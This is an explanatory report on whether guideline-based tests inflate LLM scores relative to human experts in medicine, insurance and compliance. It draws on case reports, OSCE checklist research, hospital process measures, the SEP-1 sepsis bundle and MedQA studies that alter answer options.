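# Do codified protocols make AI look more competent than it is in medicine, insurance and compliance?

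## What it would mean for protocols to inflate a score

Medicine, insurance and regulatory compliance run largely on written rules. Doctors work with clinical practice guidelines, claims handlers with the wording of a policy, and compliance officers at banks with procedures that government examiners inspect. Most of the AI systems that researchers now test in these fields are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text. Many of the tests come from the same rules. A question describes a situation, and the right answer is whatever the rule prescribes. Companies and researchers cite the scores as evidence that a model performs like an expert. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of an expert's skill lies in knowing the rules, and how much in handling the people and claims that the rules do not fit.

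A published case report describes one such person, an 87-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, chronic heart failure, high blood pressure and low potassium. She took five drugs, though not reliably, including diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, and furosemide, a diuretic, which rids the body of excess water. Her feet were swollen, her gait was unsteady, and a recent scan showed her heart pumping more weakly than before. In *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) put her case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that cites guidelines and similar documents. Its plan, explicitly "guideline-directed", raised the furosemide dose to clear the swelling and added two more kinds of drug.

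Her own doctor had done nearly the opposite. Diltiazem can cause swelling, and the furosemide prescribed to treat hers was making her low potassium worse. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new symptom and prescribes another drug for it. The doctor replaced the diltiazem with a different blood-pressure drug, cut the furosemide, and switched a twice-daily pill to a once-daily version because she was missing doses. Both the heart condition and the swelling improved. Two versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians also missed the cascade, although they recognised that the missed doses mattered.

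The outcome suggests that the guideline treatment was wrong for her, though a single case report cannot show how she would have fared on the other plan. An examiner using the heart-failure guideline would still have had good reason to give the AI's plan the higher mark.

### Inflation is a claim about rank

The AI did worse than that doctor, but this doesn't show that it was worse than doctors in general. Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, studied 120 veterans aged 66 or over who may have been through a similar chain of events, in which a nerve-pain drug causes swelling and a clinician prescribes a diuretic for it. The clinicians almost never recorded any suspicion of the nerve-pain drug. Some may have suspected it without writing it down, but it is more likely that human experts often miss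 these cases too.

A complaint about protocols and test scores therefore has to be about how AI compares with experts. A codified protocol is a written rule, guideline or procedure for what a professional should do in a described situation. An off-protocol case is one where the written rules don't cover the situation, conflict, or lead to the wrong answer for the particular person or claim. Judgment means choosing well in an off-protocol case, including knowing when to depart from a rule. Protocols inflate a score when AI ranks higher on it, relative to human experts, than it would on outcomes across the real mix of cases.

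If a guideline-based exam overstates the competence of doctors and AI equally, both scores are too high but their ranking doesn't change. Protocols inflate the AI's score relative to the experts' only if its performance drops more than theirs on cases the protocol doesn't cover. The result also depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with and the conditions they worked under. A model can outscore doctors because they were rushed and had no reference books, which has nothing to do with guidelines.

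### Why the documented rule is the safe one

For much of the twentieth century, American courts judged doctors accused of negligence against custom, or what physicians in good standing ordinarily did. *Regarded as Competent*, a legal article on the standard of care, traces the move away from that test. In 2024 the members of the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, approved a summary of medical malpractice law. It requires the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" and treats custom as evidence of that standard. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) notes that states may adopt it at different times and to different degrees.

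Under it, a doctor who complied with a relevant and authoritative guideline may use that compliance to show that she met an acceptable standard of care, but a patient who shows only that the doctor departed from a guideline has not proved negligence. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) gives an example. A doctor tells a low-risk woman that she does not need a mammogram every year, in line with a national task force's advice. Twenty months after her last scan, the woman has stage 3 breast cancer. If she sues with an expert witness who prefers annual screening, the doctor can use the guideline to get the dispute before a jury without an expert of her own. If the woman instead has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to screen yearly, her claim fails.

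Hall was answering Stewart and Peck (2025), who object in *A BRIDGE TOO FAR* that this lets doctors defend themselves with guidelines that patients cannot use against them. They add that many guidelines contradict one another or come from bodies with conflicts of interest. Hall replies that compliance is never conclusive, that a patient's experts can still attack the guideline, and that the asymmetry is justified because more than one approach is often reasonable. Whoever is right about the law, doctors have an incentive to follow the guideline, because raising the 87-year-old's furosemide is easy to defend by pointing to a document, while cutting it requires an argument about her in particular. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that when AI reasoning rests on guidelines, it can end up "merely defensible rather than accurate".

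Doctors respond to legal risk partly through defensive medicine, which means departing from sound care to avoid liability, whether by ordering extra tests or by avoiding risky patients and procedures. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* cites a rate of 93% among high-risk physicians in the United States and a range across countries from 6.7% to 99.8%, so wide that the underlying surveys almost certainly measured different things. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis that puts the worldwide share at about three-quarters. The habits that the Turkish doctors reported most often included more imaging, more consultations and fuller documentation. Following a guideline is usually sound care, so it is usually not defensive. It becomes defensive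 when a doctor suspects that the guideline does not fit but follows it anyway to avoid liability, which is a narrower habit than these surveys measure.

In banking the pressure comes from audits. Federal examiners inspect the anti-money-laundering programs that US banks must run. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau responsible for the rules, proposed in April to move these programs away from a purely "check-the-box" exercise and from "mere technical compliance". It also concedes that its existing program rules contain no standard for effectiveness. A bank could therefore satisfy an examiner with complete files and still be poor at helping to catch criminals. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the change was still a proposal in late October, and the Federal Reserve had published a matching one in July, under which its supervisors would concentrate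 on "significant or systemic" failures. Insurers face the same pressure even without a regulator, because a policy is a contract, and a claims handler who pays or refuses under a particular clause can point to it if the customer appeals.

### How the rule gets into the answer key

A test can reproduce this caution by leaving out off-protocol cases, or by including them and marking the protocol's answer as correct.

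Kaul and Khurshid built an example of wrong marking. A 28-year-old woman had repeated attacks of pancreatitis that her doctors could not explain. After finding an unusual variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis, they gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the attacks stopped. This was off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Such use is ordinary medicine and makes up 30% to 80% of all prescribing in some fields. Drug labels do not discuss it, because their purpose is to restrain manufacturers' marketing. Yet the questions in a benchmark called RxQA were generated from these labels, and Google's model Gemini then used the labels to check that the marked answers were right and the others wrong.

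Kaul and Khurshid ran those two checks on a question about this patient, and the answer "ineffective" passed both. When they attached the published case report, Gemini chose the correct answer, that the drug was effective with low certainty. They then tried an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, with the report still attached, and Gemini correctly answered that the drug would not work. Gemini could reason about the case, but the document it had to treat as true had misled it. Pharmacists also review the real RxQA questions, but they didn't review this one, so the example shows a weakness in the automated checks, not how many bad questions the benchmark contains. Still, a test with such a question would mark a model that had learned the label correct and a specialist who knew about the gene wrong.

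### An invented example: 98% against 92%

Leaving cases out can change the ranking just as much. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 90% of a profession's work is routine, meaning a protocol gives the right answer, and 10% is off-protocol. An AI gets 98% of the routine cases and 50% of the off-protocol cases right, while experts get 92% and 80%.

Over 1,000 cases, 900 routine and 100 off-protocol, the AI makes 18 routine errors and 50 off-protocol errors, a total of 68. The experts make 72 routine errors and 20 off-protocol errors, a total of 92. The AI is ahead, with 93.2% correct against 90.8%. Now suppose that an off-protocol error does five times as much harm as a routine one, so each off-protocol case counts five times. The AI's weighted errors total 18 + 250 = 268 and the experts' total 72 + 100 = 172, out of a possible 900 + 500 = 1,400. The experts now lead by about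 88% to 81%, although nobody's ability has changed.

| Off-protocol share of cases | Cost of an off-protocol error | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (does not arise) | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| 10% | Same as a routine error | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| 20% | Same as a routine error | 88.4% | 89.6% |
| 10% | Five times a routine error | 80.9% | 87.7% |

The AI scores 6 points higher than the experts on routine cases and 30 points lower on off-protocol ones. If *p* is the share of cases that are off-protocol and *w* is the harm from an error there relative to a routine error, the experts do better overall when 30*wp* is greater than 6(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, that happens when an off-protocol error is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a routine one. If *p* is 1%, it has to be almost 20 times as harmful. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the experts do better once off-protocol cases exceed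 one-sixth of the work. A test built only from guideline questions sets *p* to zero, so it shows the AI ahead by 98 to 92 whatever the real values of *p* and *w*.

Real values of *p* are hard to find. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* cites a finding that nine in ten patients seen in general practice have more than one chronic condition, while most guidelines deal with a single disease. Nine in ten is surely far too high an estimate of *p*, because a patient with three chronic conditions can come in with an ordinary sore throat. The paper also describes how researchers combined the guidelines for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with several common illnesses and arrived at 12 medications, with a risk that some would interact badly. Nearly two decades later, Scherer and Burgers (2024), in *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, still held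 single-disease guidelines partly responsible for excess treatment.

### What sort of evidence could settle it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A licensing exam has construct validity as a test of clinical skill only if people who score higher on it also handle patients better.

The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and reported significant gaps. The problem also arises outside medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on LLM benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

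Exam-style tests are the most common kind of evidence and the easiest to produce. They show whether a model knows the protocol, and a fair number include human scores for comparison. They usually resemble what quality assessors call a process measure, which scores whether someone took the prescribed steps.

Cases that no protocol covers test judgment more directly. If protocols do inflate scores, AI should compare less well with experts on these cases than on exam questions. But the answers are hard to grade. With no rule to consult, test-makers usually ask a panel of experts, who can agree on a wrong answer. Clinicians see what happened to the patients they treated but never what would have happened under another plan, which limits how much experience alone can teach them about treatment.

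An outcome measure scores what happened afterwards, such as recovery, death, a denial reversed on appeal or a crime detected. Testing for inflation as defined here requires this kind of evidence, and there is very little of it. Starting from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs, Kaul and Khurshid found 789 that at least nominally concerned treatment. Of those, 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that involved real outcomes. The limited experience with deployed systems suggests that outcomes still need to be measured. According to *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, and others with modest benchmark scores have brought real clinical benefit.

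### Other reasons a good score may not carry over

A gap between test and practice is not yet evidence about protocols, because at least three other things produce one.

The model may have seen the questions before, because the text LLMs are trained on includes published exam questions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that 49 did not address this risk, which researchers call contamination. A model that scored well by memorizing questions would do worse on any new question, including a routine one that a guideline settles completely. If codified protocols explained the score instead, the model would not do worse on new routine questions, so testing it on them can help distinguish the two explanations.

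The format may also give the answer away. Multiple-choice options contain clues, for example. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes medical questions that come with an image but that a model can answer from the text alone. A high score on those questions overstates how well the model would do when the diagnosis depends on the image. Testers can expose this by changing the format while keeping the medical content the same.

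In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomized trial in which members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong in a described medical case. Given the full case in a single prompt, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. People using the models managed 34%, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap into steps. Replacing the doctors' wording with the patients' own lowered the score from 95% to 83%, and letting the conversation run over several turns lowered it to 64%. They attribute the last 30 points to factors outside the conversation, chiefly that a person makes the final decision instead of the model. The split is rough because the size of each step depends on the order of the steps. But the total drop is large, and off-protocol cases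 aren't needed to explain it, because the models could already name the right condition nearly every time when given the full case.

Several of these causes can act at once, and a contaminated multiple-choice exam made from guidelines would involve three of the four. Researchers can learn much about codification only from an experiment that varies one cause and holds the others constant.

### The case that protocol is most of competence

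There is a serious argument that the worry about judgment is misplaced. Guidelines draw on evidence from large numbers of patients and trials, and most of them cover relatively common conditions, which are the ones most patients have. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) treats following them as an essential prerequisite for safe clinical use. It also found that models could often identify a recommendation but still fail to apply it properly in a conversation, so adherence is a harder test than it sounds. Process also matters, because a doctor who reaches the right answer by a reckless route has not shown much competence. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as final outputs.

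The invented example can also be read this way. The experts made 72 routine errors to the AI's 18, and every one of those errors harms somebody. Real professionals also appear to have plenty of room to improve. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies that put doctors' agreement with guidelines at only 55% to 60%. If most departures from guidelines are lapses, a model that follows the rules would do patients a great deal of good and deserve its high score. Research showing that simple rules often beat expert judgment supports this reading.

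The argument depends on why doctors depart from guidelines. Some departures certainly come from outdated training or ignorance. Others may reflect the kind of judgment that helped the 87-year-old, but a guideline-based score counts both as mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid mention a 2022 study of doctors as relatives, which suggests that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when the patient is a member of their own family. They interpret this as a sign of more nuanced, personal care. But doctors could also be laxer with their relatives, and we can't tell which explanation is right from adherence alone.

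## Human clinicians scored by checklists, exams and patient outcomes

Long before anyone tested an LLM, medical educators were arguing about whether a doctor who skips expected steps is careless or skilled. Much of their evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a circuit of short timed stations. At many stations, an actor plays a patient while an examiner watches. The examiner may tick off items on a checklist, such as asking about sleep or alcohol, or give a global rating, an overall judgment of how well the candidate handled the encounter.

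### The experienced doctors who scored worst

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) had 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents (qualified doctors still in specialty training) and 14 practising family physicians each conduct two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients. An examiner scored each interview on a checklist, marking every item as done or not done, and on a global rating. The family physicians scored significantly better than the students and residents on the global ratings, but significantly worse than both groups on the checklists.

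The usual explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer, more targeted questions. UW Pressbooks' *Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses*, a teaching text, says that experts collect much less information than novices and are still more likely to reach the right diagnosis. A student who doesn't yet know which facts matter has good reason to ask about everything, and gets credit for each checklist item covered. An experienced doctor forms a hypothesis from the first few answers, then asks questions that distinguish it from the next most likely one. If she needs only nine of the 20 items on a checklist, she scores 45%.

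This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Hodges and his co-authors also asked everyone for a diagnosis, once after two minutes and again at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. With fourteen people per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but its evidence that the physicians were better is the examiners' opinion, and examiners may simply like the manner of an experienced colleague.

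A follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), tried to identify what the experienced doctors did differently. The researchers classified every utterance in video recordings of interviews by 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said, and the rest included empathy, explanation and summing up. But only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification".

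### Where checklists work as well as ratings

Two psychiatric interviews are a narrow basis for a general rule about checklists. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested the rule on internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training, using 27 stations from three rounds of an OSCE. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations, just under half. This doesn't establish that checklist scores always rise as much as ratings, but it does make the 1999 pattern look unusual. Wood and Pugh advise examiners to choose a method by the purpose of the exam and not to assume that ratings capture expertise better.

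Their study tested only candidates who were still in training, though, while the fall in checklist scores found in 1999 was among practising physicians. Residents sit exams regularly, so they know they should ask a question even if they can guess the answer.

How well checklists measure competence also depends on the task. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, cite a 2015 review of 45 studies that found the case for checklists stronger than earlier work had implied. Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76 across the studies that reported both, but most of the 45 studies concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 doctors on another technical skill, ultrasound scanning of the heart, and both a checklist and a global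 rating separated the more expert from the less expert. Chumley, in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that checklists suit tasks with one best way of doing them, which a diagnostic interview lacks. A family doctor may omit a question because she already has the answer, whereas a surgeon who omits a step has probably made a mistake.

Better checklist design can fix part of the problem. The checklist in the invented example above rewards thoroughness, because every item counts the same whether or not it helps to settle the diagnosis. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations in which scores generalized better when the checklist contained only items that distinguish between competing diagnoses. Another option is to give important items more points. Homer and colleagues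 rescored a 13-station final-year exam at a British medical school without the examiners' item weights. The pass decision changed for eight candidates, who made up 3% of the class but, by the researchers' estimate, about 30% of the candidates near the borderline. The weighted scores also agreed more closely with the examiners' overall grades. Anyone who grades AI answers with an additive rubric, which gives a point for each item mentioned, faces the same choice about what to reward.

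### Hospitals that follow the steps

An examiner's rating is an opinion, so studies that follow real patients are a harder test. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the public insurance program for older Americans, has published process measures for most US hospitals since the mid-2000s. The first ten covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and recorded, for example, whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival and whether pneumonia patients got antibiotics promptly. Clinical studies supported each step, so one would expect hospitals that took these steps more reliably to have fewer deaths.

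Hospitals that scored higher on Medicare's performance measures had slightly lower death rates. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, compared the scores of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Compared with hospitals at the 25th percentile on the measures, those at the 75th had heart attack death rates that were 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days and 1.2 points lower after a year. The gap was no more than 0.2 points for heart failure and no more than 0.5 for pneumonia.

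In *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006) compared 962 hospitals' scores on heart attack measures with their 30-day death rates. Together, the measures explained 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals, so patients could learn very little from the scores about where they were more likely to survive.

Other researchers read similar data more favourably. Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) describes work by Jha and others at Harvard, who found that high performance went with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of three conditions. This effect looks much larger than the heart attack figures above, mostly because it is given as a relative change in odds rather than in percentage points. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, odds 7% to 15% lower mean a death rate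 about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower, which is close to those figures. A Medicare official quoted in California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings* said that Werner and Bradlow would probably have found larger gaps if they had used all 22 measures that existed by then.

Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, used clinical studies to estimate how many deaths the measured treatments should have prevented. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference in deaths between hospitals was three times as large, so treatments such as aspirin cannot explain all of it. The scores probably predict deaths partly because hospitals that reliably give aspirin are also well run in ways that nobody scored, such as having enough nurses or noticing quickly when a patient gets worse.

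So the process score was partly a marker for unmeasured quality. Such a marker is useful when whatever is being scored resembles the cases used to establish the link. It is much less reliable when someone can raise the score without improving the underlying quality. Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality* describes research which found that requiring hospitals to publish their scores did not reduce deaths beyond the existing trend. An AI system that always recommends aspirin is an extreme case, because it can get the measured step right without any of the staffing or vigilance that accompanied that step in hospitals.

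### The sepsis bundle

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It causes more than 350,000 deaths a year in the United States. Because it looks different from one patient to the next, it is hard to write a single protocol for, but Medicare has had one, called SEP-1, since 2015. Within three hours, staff must measure the patient's lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain), take blood cultures and give antibiotics. If blood pressure is low or lactate is very high, they must also give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is more than two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Some patients need further steps by the sixth hour. Medicare counts a case as a failure if staff miss any required step.

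For *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025), Rhee, Train and colleagues had clinicians read the records of 590 sepsis patients at four teaching hospitals. Staff had completed the SEP-1 bundle for 57% of the patients. Of those patients, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the rest. The researchers then adjusted in stages for differences between the two groups. The table shows the odds of death with the full bundle divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 means the odds of death were lower with the bundle.

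| Differences adjusted for (cumulative) | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Source of the infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Complications in the clinical picture | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

The apparent benefit disappeared. The last interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm, so the study can't show that the bundle is useless. The patients who did not receive the full bundle were harder cases, less likely to have a fever and more likely to be in shock or confused. For 33% of them, the main problem was something other than a bacterial infection, compared with 21% of the patients who received the full bundle.

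The records only partly support the idea that doctors were marked down for using their judgment. The most common failure was giving too little fluid, which a doctor might do deliberately if a patient's heart or kidneys could not cope with more. But such patients were not significantly more common among the failures. The next most common failure was not repeating the lactate test, which looks more like an oversight.

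The wider literature also gives the bundle little support. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, found 17 studies, none of them a randomized trial and none with a low risk of bias. Twelve compared patients or hospitals by compliance, and five of those found fewer deaths. The largest of the five covered 245,740 Medicare patients, and the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower among those who received the full bundle, a very large effect if it is real. Another study of similar size, which compared whole hospitals, found no reduction in deaths. The remaining five studies compared deaths before and after SEP-1 began, which avoids comparing patients who are easy to treat with patients who are hard to treat. Only one of them found an improvement, and it did not account for the possibility that deaths were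 already falling.

Medicare has nevertheless started to pay hospitals by their SEP-1 results. For fiscal year 2026, the measure is part of a safety category worth a quarter of a hospital's total score, according to Quality Reporting Center (2024), a Medicare contractor. Its *FY2026 Hospital VBP Quick Reference Guide* (2025) lists an achievement threshold of 59.7% compliance and a benchmark of 84.4%. In 2023, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional bodies had asked Medicare to retire SEP-1 and measure outcomes. Sepsis Alliance, a patient group, wants to keep SEP-1 alongside outcome measures because, it says, no other national measure checks whether patients get timely care. The American Hospital Association reports that Medicare's payment rule for fiscal 2027 adds one outcome measure, how many sepsis patients return to hospital, though this measure will not affect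 payments for another year.

An AI system that ordered every SEP-1 step on time for every patient would easily outscore the four teaching hospitals, which scored 57%, but the research so far gives only weak grounds for expecting more of its patients to survive. That would be inflation as this report defines it, though nobody has run the experiment.

### Exam scores and deaths

Higher scores on written exams have been linked to better patient outcomes. In *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (2024), Norcini and colleagues matched the licensing exam scores of 1,765 doctors to nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for five conditions, including heart failure, stroke and pneumonia. After they adjusted for differences between patients, hospitals and doctors, each increase of one standard deviation in a doctor's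 score was associated with about 5.5% lower odds of death in hospital.

Gray and colleagues found something similar the same year in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, which followed nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and their Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on their specialty's certification exam had a seven-day death rate about 8% lower, in relative terms, than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The ratings that training programs had given these doctors during residency did not predict patients' outcomes.

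This result is a reason not to treat the 1999 checklist study as conclusive. In that study, the evidence that experienced doctors were better came from an observer's overall impression. In this one, the overall impressions of people who had worked with the doctors for years did not predict which patients would live, but scores on an exam made up of questions with agreed answers did. Knowing the agreed answer seems to be a real part of being a good doctor.

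It is less clear that the same holds for an LLM. Everyone in both studies had finished medical school and residency, so they could all examine a patient and notice when someone looked ill. Among them, a high score probably goes along with diligence and a habit of keeping up with research, which would help patients even when nothing from the exam comes up. An LLM with a high score may have neither trait, or may have different strengths that doctors lack.

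### When a formula beats the expert

The strongest reason to doubt expert judgment comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared forecasts that professionals made by weighing the facts about a person in their heads with forecasts from formulas that combined the facts the same way every time. The forecasts covered questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. Meehl found that the formulas generally did as well or better.

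*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. More experienced professionals did not close the gap. Professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although one would expect human insight to help most then.

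Meehl described the main exception. A formula might predict, quite accurately, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. The broken leg makes this an off-protocol case because it is a decisive fact that the rule doesn't cover. The case of the 87-year-old whose swelling came from her own blood-pressure drug was somewhat similar. But Grove's results suggest that professionals also see exceptions where there are none. If they overrode the formula only when they had good reason to, they would have beaten it far more often.

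This research is a good argument for using rules that have been tested against outcomes, but a much weaker one for treating agreement with any written rule as competence. A prediction formula is accurate because somebody fitted it to earlier cases and then checked it on new ones. Some guidelines rest on large trials, which are at least as good a basis, but others rest on weaker evidence. SEP-1, for example, gained considerable authority before anyone had established that following it saves lives. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also concerned diagnosis or prediction, which are different tasks from choosing a treatment.

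Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert. The situation must offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

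By that standard, medical judgment deserves trust only in some areas. A doctor who changes a diuretic can see within days or weeks whether the swelling has gone down, and she may see hundreds of such patients over her career. But a doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent a stroke ten years from now learns almost nothing from any one patient. Off-protocol cases are especially hard to learn from because each kind may be so rare that even a busy specialist sees only a handful. Feedback can be even scarcer outside medicine. A claims handler rarely finds out whether a refusal was wrong unless the customer appeals, and a bank's compliance officer can report suspicious payments for years without hearing whether any led to a criminal.

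## Licensing-exam questions with the familiar answer removed

MedQA, the best-known test of medical AI, is a set of multiple-choice questions based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which most doctors must pass before they can practise in the country. Doctors with high scores on that exam turned out to have fewer patients die. A typical MedQA question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and offers four or five options, one of which counts as correct.

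In 2024 it was still an open question whether LLMs could reason about such cases. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on MedQA in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* Scores then rose fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 91% on the four-option version and GPT-5 got 95.8%, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). Vals AI, a testing company, no longer adds new models to its *MedQA* leaderboard because the top scores are so close together. In April 2026 OpenAI's o1, by then more than a year old, led with 96.5%, and two much newer models were within 0.2 points of it. Models score similarly on other countries' exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's.

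Many descriptions of medical AI as "expert-level" are based on scores like these, which have also added to the pressure to use it on patients. But a model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data (contamination), or because it has seen hundreds of similar questions and remembers which answer goes with which description. Researchers have tried to distinguish this kind of recall from medical reasoning by altering the questions.

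### A correct answer that isn't on the list

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician removed the questions where this wasn't the right choice, leaving 68. The patient and the wrong options stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the answer from the facts should have done about as well on the changed questions as on the originals.

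In the published example, the correct option was "Reassurance". An invented question of the same kind describes a two-day-old baby who is feeding well and has no fever, but has a blotchy rash with a few tiny pustules. The options are reassurance, an antibiotic, an antiviral drug, a steroid cream and a skin biopsy. The rash is common and harmless and clears up by itself, so the answer is reassurance. The altered version describes the same baby but replaces "reassurance" with "None of the other answers". A doctor who recognises the rash will reject all four interventions and choose the new option, but a model that has mostly learned to connect this description with the word "reassurance" may pick the antibiotic.

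All six models did worse on the altered questions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, lost the least accuracy. The exact size of each model's drop is uncertain because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points. But the drops at the bottom of the table are far too large to be noise.

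Bedi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models match patterns more than they reason. That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder in themselves. A candidate can choose "reassurance" if she thinks it is better than the alternatives, whereas to choose "None of the other answers" she has to be sure that every alternative is wrong. Doctors would very likely lose points too, though nobody knows how many because none took the altered test.

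In a larger experiment, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA and two other sets of questions, sometimes replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" and varying the number of wrong options. The newest model was the chat version of GPT-5.2, which the paper describes as the state of the art at the time. Replacing the correct answer lowered its MedQA score from 95.5% to 92.0% when there was one wrong option, and from 90.5% to 65.0% when there were four.

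If GPT-5.2 had a 92% chance of rejecting each wrong option, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject all four about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). On that crude assumption, having four chances to err instead of one would account for roughly three-quarters of the 25.5-point drop. A model could have this problem even if it reasoned fairly well about each option.

Flawed questions may explain some of the rest. Bedi's clinician threw out 32 of the 100 altered questions, but Guo and colleagues report no such check on the 400 they gave GPT-5.2. When a question asks for the best next step, removing that step from the options may make the second-best one a good answer. If about a third of the 400 had this defect, a flawless doctor would choose "None of the above" only about 68% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's 65%.

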